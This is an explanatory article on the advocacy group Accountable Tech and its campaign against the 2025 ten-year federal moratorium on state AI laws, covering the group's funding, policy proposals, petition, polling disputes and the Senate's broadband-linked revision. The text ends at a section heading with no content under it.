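# Accountable Tech's campaign against the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

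## Accountable Tech and its federal advocacy on AI and elections, 2020 to early 2025

Accountable Tech was a small American advocacy group that campaigned for legal limits on large technology companies. It launched in May 2020 and announced in August 2025 that it was closing. In its last months it opposed the AI moratorium, a provision House Republicans had put into the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their artificial intelligence laws for ten years. Accountable Tech helped run a petition against the provision and signed a coalition letter against a revised version. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

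Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state law by writing a federal rule on the same matter, or by forbidding states to act while setting no federal rule itself. The moratorium was of the second kind.

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, which in practice lets the minority party block them. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so legislators are tempted to use it for measures that have little to do with the budget. The Byrd rule exists to keep those measures out. Any senator can object to a provision that has no budgetary effect, or only an incidental one. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, gives an opinion on the objection, and if it is upheld, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Anyone who wants to preempt state AI laws through reconciliation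 therefore has to tie the preemption to federal spending or revenue.

### The group and its money

Nicole Gill and Jesse Lehrich founded Accountable Tech six months before the 2020 presidential election. Lehrich had been a foreign affairs spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to The Washington Times (2020). Gill had led national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the defense of the Affordable Care Act, according to Accountable Tech's *About Our Leadership*. That page lists four leaders and does not include Lehrich. At launch, the group aimed to press companies to fight "the proliferation of online misinformation, deception, and manipulation", according to a press clipping on Accountable Tech's site, *Twitter becomes Trump’s latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (2020).

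Accountable Tech wanted Facebook and Twitter to switch off the algorithms that showed users trending topics for the last weeks of the 2020 campaign, and to certify "Platform Poll Watchers" who would police content. Both companies temporarily disabled some algorithmic tools. *About Our Impact*, the group's timeline of its campaigns, lists many of that autumn's changes as things the group had proposed. It is hard to judge how much credit the group deserves, since by its own account the platforms were under "extreme public pressure" at the time.

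In March 2021 Accountable Tech turned from particular posts to the platforms' business model, launching a coalition to ban what it called surveillance advertising, meaning ads targeted using personal data collected about users. The coalition argued that such ads had enabled radicalization and had given the platforms a dominant advantage over the ads that pay for journalism. NBC News, in a clipping on Accountable Tech's *Disinformation* page, counted 38 member groups at the start, and Accountable Tech later put the figure at more than 50. That September Accountable Tech filed a 65-page petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to ban the practice as an "unfair method of competition". It argued that the company with the most extensive surveillance always wins. No ban followed, and two years later the group was still asking for one.

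Accountable Tech was legally a trade name of the North Fund, a Washington nonprofit, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Democratic-tied dark money network Arabella Advisors behind ‘youth’ tech lobbying groups* (2023). The North Fund is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby freely for its cause and need not publish its donors' names. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows $43.2 million in contributions, $7.1 million in fees to outside lobbyists and $2.9 million spent on a technology program, mostly in grants. None of these figures is Accountable Tech's own budget. The fund also works on health care, the environment and LGBTQ rights, among other things. Arabella Advisors, a for-profit consultancy that managed a family of left-leaning nonprofits, kept the fund's books.

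The North Fund received $104.9 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, according to Grantable's *North Fund* page, which is compiled from tax filings. Of this, $85.5 million came from the New Venture Fund and the Sixteen Thirty Fund, which are also in the Arabella network. The Ford Foundation did disclose its support, and its *New Venture Fund* entry records $200,000 in October 2023 for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, to organize advocates from tech justice, labor and climate groups around AI governance.

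Conservative outlets called this "dark money", political spending whose original donors stay hidden, as in The Blaze's *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on 'unaccountable Big Tech'*. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Shape-Shifting DC Dark Money Group Disguising Liberal Campaigns Across the Country* listed Accountable Tech as one of the North Fund's fronts. Scott Walter, president of the conservative Capital Research Center, told the Washington Examiner that Arabella was running such campaigns "at the behest of left-wing megadonors".

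The label is mostly fair. The large sums come through intermediaries, so outsiders can't tell who gave them. "Left-wing" is also fair, since the group's senior staff had worked for Clinton, Biden and EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women. But Walter's claim goes beyond the evidence, because the Examiner gives no instance of a donor choosing a campaign or a position for Accountable Tech. The Blaze summarized the group's AI proposals at some length but offered no argument against them.

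### Zero Trust AI Governance

Those proposals came out in August 2023, just before the DEF CON hacker conference. Accountable Tech wrote them with the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington. "Zero trust" is a computer security term for networks that trust no user or device without checking it. Ben Winters of EPIC, who helped write the proposals, told CyberScoop that they wanted to "flip the premise" that companies should regulate themselves.

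Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) came out while industry leaders were warning of human extinction and publicly asking for regulation. The three groups saw this as a way to delay, in which companies talked about the far future, asked for a new agency, and praised slow processes while they kept releasing products. In the Accountable Tech press release, Lehrich called it a "fiction" that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate.

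The first principle was therefore to enforce existing laws. The groups listed seven anti-discrimination and credit statutes, from the Civil Rights Act to the Americans with Disabilities Act, that agencies should apply when software automates unlawful discrimination. They wanted the FTC to pursue scams and false claims about AI, and to keep making companies delete algorithms trained on ill-gotten data, a remedy the groups considered an effective deterrent. They wanted competition authorities to pursue tying, exclusive dealing and harmful data acquisitions. They also held that Section 230, which shields online services from liability for what third parties post, should not protect generative AI, and they urged officials to file briefs in the lawsuits that would settle the question.

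None of this needed a new statute, so it was the quickest route, but it depended on agency officials willing to act. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, which Accountable Tech condemned as illegal.

Under the second principle the groups wanted flat prohibitions that a regulator could apply without much interpretation. They distrusted any regime that relied mainly on auditing, above all when the company audits itself or hires the auditor. In their view such schemes strengthen the big firms and overburden the small ones. The practices they would have banned outright were:

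- software that reads people's emotions or guesses their state of mind from biometric data
- predictive policing
- identifying people at a distance by their faces or bodies, for instance with cameras in the street
- social scoring, meaning the rating of people by their behavior
- leaving decisions to hire, fire or manage workers entirely to software

The groups' data proposals would have stopped companies from collecting sensitive information beyond what a requested product strictly needs, barred biometric data collection in schools, workplaces, housing and hiring, and banned surveillance advertising. Their most radical proposal would have prohibited dominant cloud providers from owning, or having a beneficial interest in, large-scale commercial AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing, which AI developers need to train and run large models. Under the proposal, Google would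 have had to give up either its cloud business or its large commercial models. As precedent, the groups cited American laws that had separated railroads and banks from businesses that depended on them.

The third principle put the burden of proof on companies. It was modeled on drug approval, in which a manufacturer has to show regulators that a product is safe and effective, and about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. An AI company would have to document reasonably foreseeable harms and its plans to reduce them, and show that the system works as advertised. Regulators could demand more testing before approval, and a public version of the company's documentation would go into a federal database. After release, the company would need annual civil rights and privacy assessments, with independent auditors who have full access to its data. It would also have to run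 a complaints channel, report serious risks promptly and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For generative AI, the principle called for provenance standards (records of where an image or recording came from) and bans on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, deceiving people to keep them from voting, and impersonation for fraud.

The plan is least detailed on approval before release. The groups wrote that it was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'", but they did not settle which agency would give the approval they wanted. It is also unclear what would prove a general-purpose language model harmless, since people can put it to almost any use, whereas a drug trial tests one product for one purpose. The groups acknowledged that a tool for spotting disease, a résumé screener and a chatbot would need very different tests, but they left others to write them.

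By early 2025 Congress had enacted none of the prohibitions and no approval regime.

### Elections

In its election work, the group asked for less, and it asked the companies rather than Congress. On September 27, 2023, Accountable Tech and partners including Common Cause and the Center for Democracy and Technology announced recommendations for the 2024 elections, according to Accountable Tech's *Leading Civil Society Groups Introduce Election Integrity Framework for Online Platforms* (2023). The recommendations were "content-agnostic", meaning that platforms could mostly carry them out without ruling on which political claims are true. This was a sensible choice because such rulings were highly contentious at the time.

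Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2023) has three parts. In the first, on friction, the coalition asked platforms to show a click-through screen before a user shares an old article, briefly stop boosting posts that spread unusually fast, and remove the share button after several rounds of resharing. The last proposal had some support from internal research at Meta, which had found that users were four times more likely to see falsehoods in a reshare of a reshare than in the news feed generally. In the part on manipulation, which dealt with AI directly, the coalition asked platforms to prohibit generated or doctored media that falsely depict election irregularities or misrepresent what public figures said or did, and to ban AI-written political ads tailored to individual voters from their personal data. Under "paper trails", it asked for regular transparency reports and data access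 for independent researchers.

In March 2024 the group graded ten platforms against this list. According to Accountable Tech's *Democracy by Design* (2024), researchers read each platform's public policies as they stood on February 16, 2024. For each recommendation, they gave 4 points for a sufficient policy, 2 for a partial one and 0 for none. They left out items that did not apply and turned the total into a percentage.

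| Platform | Resilience | Manipulation | Paper trails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 57.14% | 75% | 58.33% | 61.76% |
| Facebook | 57.14% | 50% | 50% | 52.78% |
| Snapchat | 58.33% | 50% | 16.67% | 41.18% |
| Instagram | 28.57% | 50% | 33.33% | 36.11% |
| YouTube | 28.57% | 60% | 16.67% | 33.33% |
| Threads | 14.29% | 62.50% | 8.33% | 23.53% |
| LinkedIn | 14.29% | 40% | 16.67% | 22.22% |
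| X | 35.71% | 30% | 0% | 22.22% |
| Discord | 14.29% | 25% | 16.67% | 17.65% |
| Nextdoor | 7.14% | 50% | 0% | 16.67% |

Accountable Tech's press release, *All Major Social Media Platforms Are Failing on Election Preparedness Policies* (2024), emphasized this. But the group scored platforms against the policies it wanted, and it assessed written policies rather than how platforms enforced them. X earned points despite having dismantled its election integrity team. TikTok ranked first even though it got zero on letting users adjust its algorithm, and the 2023 recommendations had cited fears that the Chinese Communist Party could weaponize that algorithm. The narrower findings are more useful. For example, only TikTok and Snapchat had policies that clearly prohibited deceptive fakes of public figures.

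On February 16, the date of that snapshot, 20 companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference promising "reasonable precautions" against deceptive AI election content, as PBS reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Gill responded in a statement from Accountable Tech (2024) that "we needed labels on AI content yesterday" and that without a strong provenance standard already in place, voters would struggle to tell truth from fiction that year.

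A year later, a review by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, supported her point about voluntary promises. The center examined the companies' own reports on what they had done, and its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) concluded that such commitments are "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight". The center reached this conclusion even though, according to its *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers took the companies' written claims as truthful and did not check them against outside information.

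Accountable Tech kept writing to the companies anyway. In June 2024 it joined the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and others in asking nine platforms to address AI-generated media and staff their election teams through Inauguration Day, as Axios reported in *Civil society groups push Big Tech to combat disinformation* (2024). Forty organizations wrote to the heads of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X on August 9. They asked in Accountable Tech's *No Deepfakes for Democracy Letter* for systems to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates and election officials before the November vote, with an exception for obvious satire. They also asked for access for researchers and for labels on all political AI content that named the tool used to make it. Elon Musk's promotion of a video with a faked Kamala Harris voice prompted the letter, according to Accountable Tech's *40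 Civil Society Orgs Demand Big Tech Take Action to Prevent Deepfakes* (2024).

The group built a public campaign on the letter in October. In *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes*, its digital director, Juarez (2024), wrote that more than ten viral election deepfakes had reached over 140 million viewers since January. That figure is close to the number of Americans who voted that November, and it almost certainly counts views, not people. Some of the fakes were also labeled, and a view doesn't mean that anyone was fooled. Juarez's point about the "liar's dividend", that the existence of deepfakes lets politicians dismiss real footage, was better supported. Trump, for example, had falsely claimed that Harris used AI to inflate the crowds at her rallies.

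By Juarez's account many companies were slow to act, and in January 2025 Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking program. Meta also said it would lift its limits on political content, which Accountable Tech had wanted. In August 2024 the group had reported that reach fell by an average of 65% for five prominent Instagram accounts, all progressive, after Meta began limiting such content. Advocates were still asking for labels and transparency in June 2026, when Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) repeated many of the earlier demands. Verified Voting, which had signed the 2024 letter, also wanted companies to commit to the Munich accord for future elections, although Gill had found that pledge too weak.

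In a fundraising email sent after a faked Biden voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home, Accountable Tech told supporters that companies "won't make meaningful reforms unless they're forced to" and that it was therefore seeking deepfake laws in the states and in Congress.

### Schumer, Biden's order and Congress

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, led the Senate's main AI effort at the time, holding closed-door "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates in late 2023. That December Accountable Tech led a coalition letter urging him to put worker protections first and to steer AI toward fairer and more sustainable results. It also sent a mobile billboard about AI's environmental harm to Capitol Hill. The Ford Foundation grant two months earlier also covered labor and climate, so here the campaign matched the grant's subjects, though it would also have matched if the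 group had told Ford its plans beforehand.

In Gill's view, the letter does not seem to have influenced Schumer much. When the resulting roadmap for legislation appeared in May 2024, she said in a statement from Accountable Tech (2024) that the forums had been "a dream scenario for the tech industry". She objected that the roadmap was concrete about industry's priorities but vague about inequality, elections and the climate. Within hours, according to Accountable Tech, the group had organized a Senate roundtable with Senator Cory Booker. It also wrote a counter-report with 13 organizations, which more than 50 groups and experts backed. This got press coverage but did not lead to a law, and in January 2025 Gill was still asking Congress for comprehensive AI legislation.

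Trump's repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, on his first day back in office, prompted that request. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. This was the closest federal policy had come to the burden-of-proof principle, although developers did not have to win approval. In Accountable Tech's statement (2025), Gill listed protections against AI fraud, discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and unsafe medical tools, and said that with the order gone "these protections disappear". This was too strong, because a president cannot repeal statutes on his own, and the group's own 2023 proposals had rested on the point that fraud and civil rights statutes already apply to AI. The repeal did end the reporting requirement for developers, and Congress did not replace it.

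On February 14, 2025, according to Accountable Tech's *Newsroom*, Gill issued a statement on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Senate had just passed unanimously. The bill made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them on request. It became law that May. The group's 2023 list had included a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes, so Congress did what the group had asked on this item. The bill's lead sponsor was Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who soon became the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate.

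### The states

Accountable Tech marks only two laws as passed in its timeline, and both are state laws. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022, often called the Kids Code, passed the legislature without a dissenting vote. Governor Wes Moore signed the Maryland Kids Code on May 9, 2024. Both laws require online services to build in safety and privacy for children by default. The federal counterpart, the Kids Online Safety Act, passed the Senate in July 2024, but House Republican leaders left it out of the year-end funding bill.

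State wins were also vulnerable to lawsuits. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged both codes. A federal appeals court narrowed an injunction against the California code in August 2024, and the district court issued a new one in March 2025. NetChoice sued over the Maryland code in February 2025, its tenth suit against a state online safety measure by Gill's count. A federal judge also paused a California law against election deepfakes in October 2024, within weeks of its signing.

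Accountable Tech and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA campaigned for California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety before release and submit to outside audits. The bill was milder than anything in the Zero Trust proposals, with no approval step and no banned uses. Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed it. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Gill called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", a quotation the group reposted under the title *California AI bill veto could allow smaller devs, models to ‘flourish’* (2024).

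Legislators can reintroduce a vetoed bill the next year, and an appeals court can lift an injunction, but a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws would have blocked any successor to SB 1047 for a decade. The moratorium also covered automated decision systems, meaning software whose output makes or heavily influences a decision about a person. A feed that picks the next video for a thirteen-year-old could plausibly count as one, so the moratorium might have applied to the Kids Codes too.

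## The House moratorium and the petition against it, May to mid-June 2025

House Republicans put the moratorium into section 43201 of the budget bill, below a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. The appropriation linked the moratorium to the budget, and it would need that link to get past the Byrd rule in the Senate.

### What the House text covered

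Under the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), for ten years no state, county or city could "enforce" any of its laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but those laws could not have been enforced until 2035. The bill did not define "enforce". A state attorney general clearly could not have sued or fined anyone under such a law. A state court probably could not have heard a private lawsuit under one either, because the bill listed civil liability among the requirements that states could not impose on AI alone.

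The moratorium's definitions were broad enough to cover ordinary credit scoring. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

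The bill spared any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. It also spared laws that met three conditions:

- the law's primary purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption
- it put no substantive requirement on AI, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way
- any fee it charged was reasonable, cost-based and equal for AI and non-AI systems

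The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so a literal reading would not exempt an ordinary fraud statute, which fails the first condition because nobody passed it to promote AI. But treating the conditions as alternatives would exempt every law without a fee, and the ban would cover almost nothing.

According to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that states would be "free" to use consumer protection laws that did not target AI. He was probably right about fraud laws, because a court could hold that they don't regulate AI. Privacy laws were in more danger. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told The Markup (2025) that one could reasonably read the exceptions as exempting them, but that nobody could count on the courts to agree.

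### An Illinois law as an example

Illinois's Video Interview Act of 2019 was in force when the House voted. Before using AI to evaluate video job interviews, the law requires employers to tell applicants, explain how the AI evaluates them, and get their consent.

The software turns a video into a score that influences whom the employer hires, so it is an automated decision system. Vendors sell it across state lines, so it has entered interstate commerce. The act bars employers from using the software on applicants who refuse, which seems clearly to restrict the software, though a defender could argue that the act regulates only employers.

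The act doesn't qualify for any of the exceptions. One requires a law to meet three conditions, and the act meets only the third, because it charges no fee. It fails the first because its purpose is to inform applicants. It fails the second because its requirements come from state law and single out AI. An employer whose own staff watch the same videos doesn't have to explain how they judge them. The exception for criminal penalties doesn't apply either, because breaking the act isn't a crime.

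Illinois would therefore have lost the power to enforce the act. A rejected applicant could still have sued for racial discrimination under federal law, but one who never learned that software had graded the interview would have had little reason to suspect it.

Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, also judged that the ban would likely void the Illinois act. The paper was written for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy and helped run the petition, but its ratings are fairly cautious. Of 16 state laws, Haykel rated six as likely to be void, eight as possibly void and two as unlikely to be void. The six included Utah's AI disclosure law, which had a Republican sponsor. The criminal penalties in a Virginia law on deepfakes would have survived under the House text, but the victims' right to sue was in doubt.

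### The House vote

House Republicans had narrowed the text shortly before the vote by adding the words on interstate commerce and the exemption for criminal penalties, which a committee spokesperson told IAPP would protect the enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the whole moratorium struck, but the Rules Committee refused.

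The House passed the bill early on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025) records no Democratic votes in favor and two Republican votes against. The vote is poor evidence of how much support the moratorium had, since the bill also carried President Trump's tax and immigration agenda.

### The petition

Accountable Tech, ARI and the consumer group Public Citizen began collecting signatures for a petition around the time of the House vote. On June 4 they announced 25,000 signatures, MacKenzie reported in *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. The petition called it "critical that states retain the ability to address the rise of online harms", according to Axios. It mentioned threats to young people, AI scams against the elderly, and the difficulties of workers and creators.

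By June 17 the petition had more than 60,000 signatures, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Consumer Reports were now among the coordinators, and ten more organizations supported the campaign. Some of the growth may have come from the new partners' mailing lists. Signers asked senators to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. The petition did not depend on any particular federal standard, so groups that disagreed about what Congress should eventually do could all back it.

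The organizers applied pressure mainly by publicizing the number of signatures. They gave the first count to Axios before the general announcement, and released the second with a direct appeal to the Senate. Common Sense Media also published *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose*, an essay by a young writer that asked readers to urge Senators Schumer, Gillibrand and Thune to oppose the moratorium. The three were odd targets, since Schumer and Gillibrand are Democrats who were never likely to vote for the bill, and Thune, as majority leader, was responsible for passing it. The announcements also gave only a national total, though a senator would mostly want to know how many of the signers were constituents.

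The Republican senators who mattered most had their own reasons to doubt the moratorium. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee said on May 21 that the ban would threaten her state's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI imitations. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had objected too. The petition had barely started by then, so it can't explain either position. Republican senators probably paid more attention to a June 3 letter against the ban from 520 state legislators than to the petition. According to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), 260 of those legislators were Republicans.

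### Alison Rice's case

Alison Rice, Accountable Tech's campaign director, called the ban "a gift to Big Tech, full stop" in the June 4 announcement and "a giveaway to Big Tech" in the June 17 announcement.

How far this is true depends on the state law. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to developers of the largest models, so a ban on laws like it mostly helps a few rich companies. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also puts duties on businesses that use high-risk AI systems, and many of those businesses are far smaller than Google. Obernolte argued that the moratorium was for small companies, and his argument has some merit for laws like Colorado's.

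Rice also called the ban "a decade-long vacation from accountability". This was an exaggeration, since federal law and state criminal penalties would still have applied. Common Sense Media's announcement also overstated the ban's effect, giving AI-generated sexual material as an example of what states could no longer crack down on. States could have lost civil remedies, but the House had exempted criminal penalties and Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May.

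Her second argument was that the companies that would benefit rely on business models that "put engagement and profit above safety and privacy". Accountable Tech had some evidence for this from May 2025, when it reported that Instagram had shown inappropriate content to every test user of its Teen Accounts, the version of the app with extra protections for minors. But Instagram is a social network funded by advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic then earned most of their money from subscriptions and business customers. An employer that buys résumé-screening software isn't paying for engagement. The argument applies better to companion chatbots, which make money by keeping users talking. At a House hearing on May 21, members repeatedly raised the case of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

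Rice said that 48 states and Puerto Rico had introduced AI legislation in 2025. She gave no source, though the figure is plausible given how many bills there were. It shows that legislators were interested, but not that 48 states had protections to lose, since introducing a bill is easy and most bills never become law.

She also said that any prohibition, "for a day or a decade", would harm consumers. This ruled out bargaining over the ban's length and went further than some of her allies did. Haykel conceded that federal preemption is "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small businesses high compliance costs. Blackburn objected to a moratorium only until Congress had passed protections of its own. These opponents agreed that Congress shouldn't remove state rules without replacing them.

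### The patchwork argument

Business groups answered on June 9 with a letter to Senate leaders, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025). The Chamber was joined by well over 100 state and local chambers of commerce and trade groups for oil producers, meat companies and wholesalers. Few of the signers represent AI developers, and they wrote mainly as buyers and users of AI, so Rice's "full stop" seems too simple.

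The groups first cited the number of state AI bills, more than 1,000 that year. They predicted a "growing patchwork" of rules that would limit AI even in states that passed none, because companies would design one national product to satisfy the strictest states. A moratorium, they said, would give Congress time to write specific rules for the whole country. They argued that small firms would suffer most without one because they can't afford to work out which rules apply where.

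The 1,000 bills have the same weakness as Rice's 48 states, since they are proposals and businesses have to comply only with the ones that pass. The Chamber's 2024 report found that 25% of small business owners were avoiding AI tools over "legal or compliance issues", but these could just as well be worries about copyright or federal law. It also found that most small businesses feared higher costs from other states' laws, which is more relevant but does not measure actual costs. The groups also cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but did not estimate how much of this state laws would prevent.

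The groups' best point is about national products. If California's rules shape what a company sells in Idaho, people in Idaho live under rules they had no vote on. But this point weakens the groups' other claim, since a company that builds one product to the strictest standard has one standard to meet instead of fifty. State AI laws also often differ without contradicting each other. An employer can get an applicant's consent in Illinois and still tell customers in Utah that they are talking to a chatbot. Complying with both laws costs money, and the burden is greater for a small firm, but legislators could exempt small firms.

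Obernolte made an argument for the ban that was not in the letter. He said state legislatures had blocked a federal privacy law because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and that they would do the same with AI. He may well be right about the states, but the House text set no deadline for Congress to pass a federal AI law, and the ban would not have ended early if Congress did nothing. Companies free of state AI rules for ten years would have had little reason to help pass federal ones.

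The letter doesn't mention China. Supporters of the moratorium cited international competition at the May 21 hearing, where some witnesses agreed with Republicans that a moratorium was needed to defend American dominance in AI. Sean Heather of the Chamber said that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. The competition with China is mostly over the most powerful models, so the argument has some force against state rules on how companies build and release those models, but almost none against the Illinois interview law, which the House text would also have blocked.

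### The poll

Both petition announcements cited a mid-May poll by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 81% of the 1,022 voters polled nationwide, including 78% of Republicans, agreed with a statement that progress in AI is exciting but risky, and that with things changing so quickly "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

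This statement would be hard to disagree with because it opens with something nearly everyone believes, describes the ban as forcing states to "sit on the sidelines", and leaves out the supporters' reasons. In another question with the same defect, 70% said Congress should not prohibit state regulation "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens".

When the pollsters asked about putting the ten-year ban into the budget bill, 59% opposed it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. The 22-point gap between the 59% and the 81% from the other question suggests that the wording mattered a lot, though the two questions weren't identical. Both of the petition organizers' announcements cited the 81% but not the 59%.

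The lower figure is fairly well supported. In a YouGov survey on June 18, Toscano and Bailey, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 directly whether they supported or opposed the ban. Opponents outnumbered supporters three to one. Most voters who had a view were therefore against the ban, including many Republicans, but the four-in-five figure is too high.

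### Vermont and New York

During the same weeks, Accountable Tech praised new state legislation of the kind the moratorium threatened. It welcomed the Vermont Kids Code on June 12 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 20, and urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the New York bill.

The Vermont law gives online services a duty of care toward minors in how they design products and use data. It also requires "proportionate age assurance", a way of working out which users are children. It takes effect at the start of 2027. On November 19, 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the state's attorney general for more time to comply with the revised rules (Jones 2026, *CCIA Urges More Time for Businesses to Comply with Vermont Age-Appropriate Design*). NetChoice, which had already challenged the California and Maryland codes, sued later that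 month. It argues that the age requirement is vague and would push websites to collect sensitive data from everyone, including adults (Sugue 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). EPIC, Accountable Tech's partner on the 2023 AI proposals, predicts in *NetChoice Destined to Lose New Lawsuits Against Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the suit will fail because courts have repeatedly rejected NetChoice's arguments. That prediction is too confident, given that NetChoice won an injunction against California's code in March 2025.

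The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to soften it, and the final law relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of such models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, though the public has no right to see the incident reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework.

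The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are very small amounts for companies of that size. In November 2026 the state opened its registration portal, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

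California's similar law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and an Illinois law starts in 2027, so the patchwork that the business groups predicted is forming, though so far it is less chaotic than they feared. New York adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, although California generally allows 15 days to report an incident. The rules could soon diverge further. A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might let New York limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*.

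## The Senate revision, the June 30 letter and the 99 to 1 vote

The House bill paired the moratorium with $500 million for the Commerce Department, but the ban would have applied however the department spent the money, so its link to the budget was weak. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, needed a closer link to satisfy the Byrd rule. On June 5 he released a text that tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal program that pays states to extend internet access. The text added $500 million to the program, let states spend BEAD money on AI infrastructure, and made the money conditional on observing the moratorium.

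### How much money was at stake

Cruz's new text would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, whether or not they took any new money, according to the wording reproduced in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). A state that enforced them anyway would also have lost access to further money under "this section", meaning the statute that governs all of BEAD. Cruz had in effect kept the House's ban and added a penalty, while leaving out the House's exemption for laws with criminal penalties. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) described a milder provision, reporting that the new text dropped the ten-year ban in favor of the funding condition.

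The parliamentarian accepted a rewritten version on June 21, according to CFO Dive. The ban was now called a "temporary pause", Axios reported in *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), though it still ran for ten years. It applied only to states that received BEAD money after the bill became law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, Cruz called the measure an "optional $500 million state AI program".

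Opponents doubted that the pause was optional. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025) that the condition still covered money under "this section". The Commerce Department had committed the original $42.45 billion to the states but still held nearly all of it, so it could have refused to release a state's share until the state accepted the pause.

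Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The state had a $317 million BEAD allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading, Utah would have had to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could pass any of its allocation to the companies building its network, even if it never asked for new money.

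Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, wrote on X that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". His statement made Cruz's description harder to believe, because an optional program could only do that if every state joined, and $500 million was unlikely to persuade them all.

On June 26, Bloomberg reported that the parliamentarian had told Cruz the pause might break the rules after all and had advised him to rewrite it. The next day's draft fixed almost everything the Center for American Progress had complained about.

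### The deal between Cruz and Blackburn

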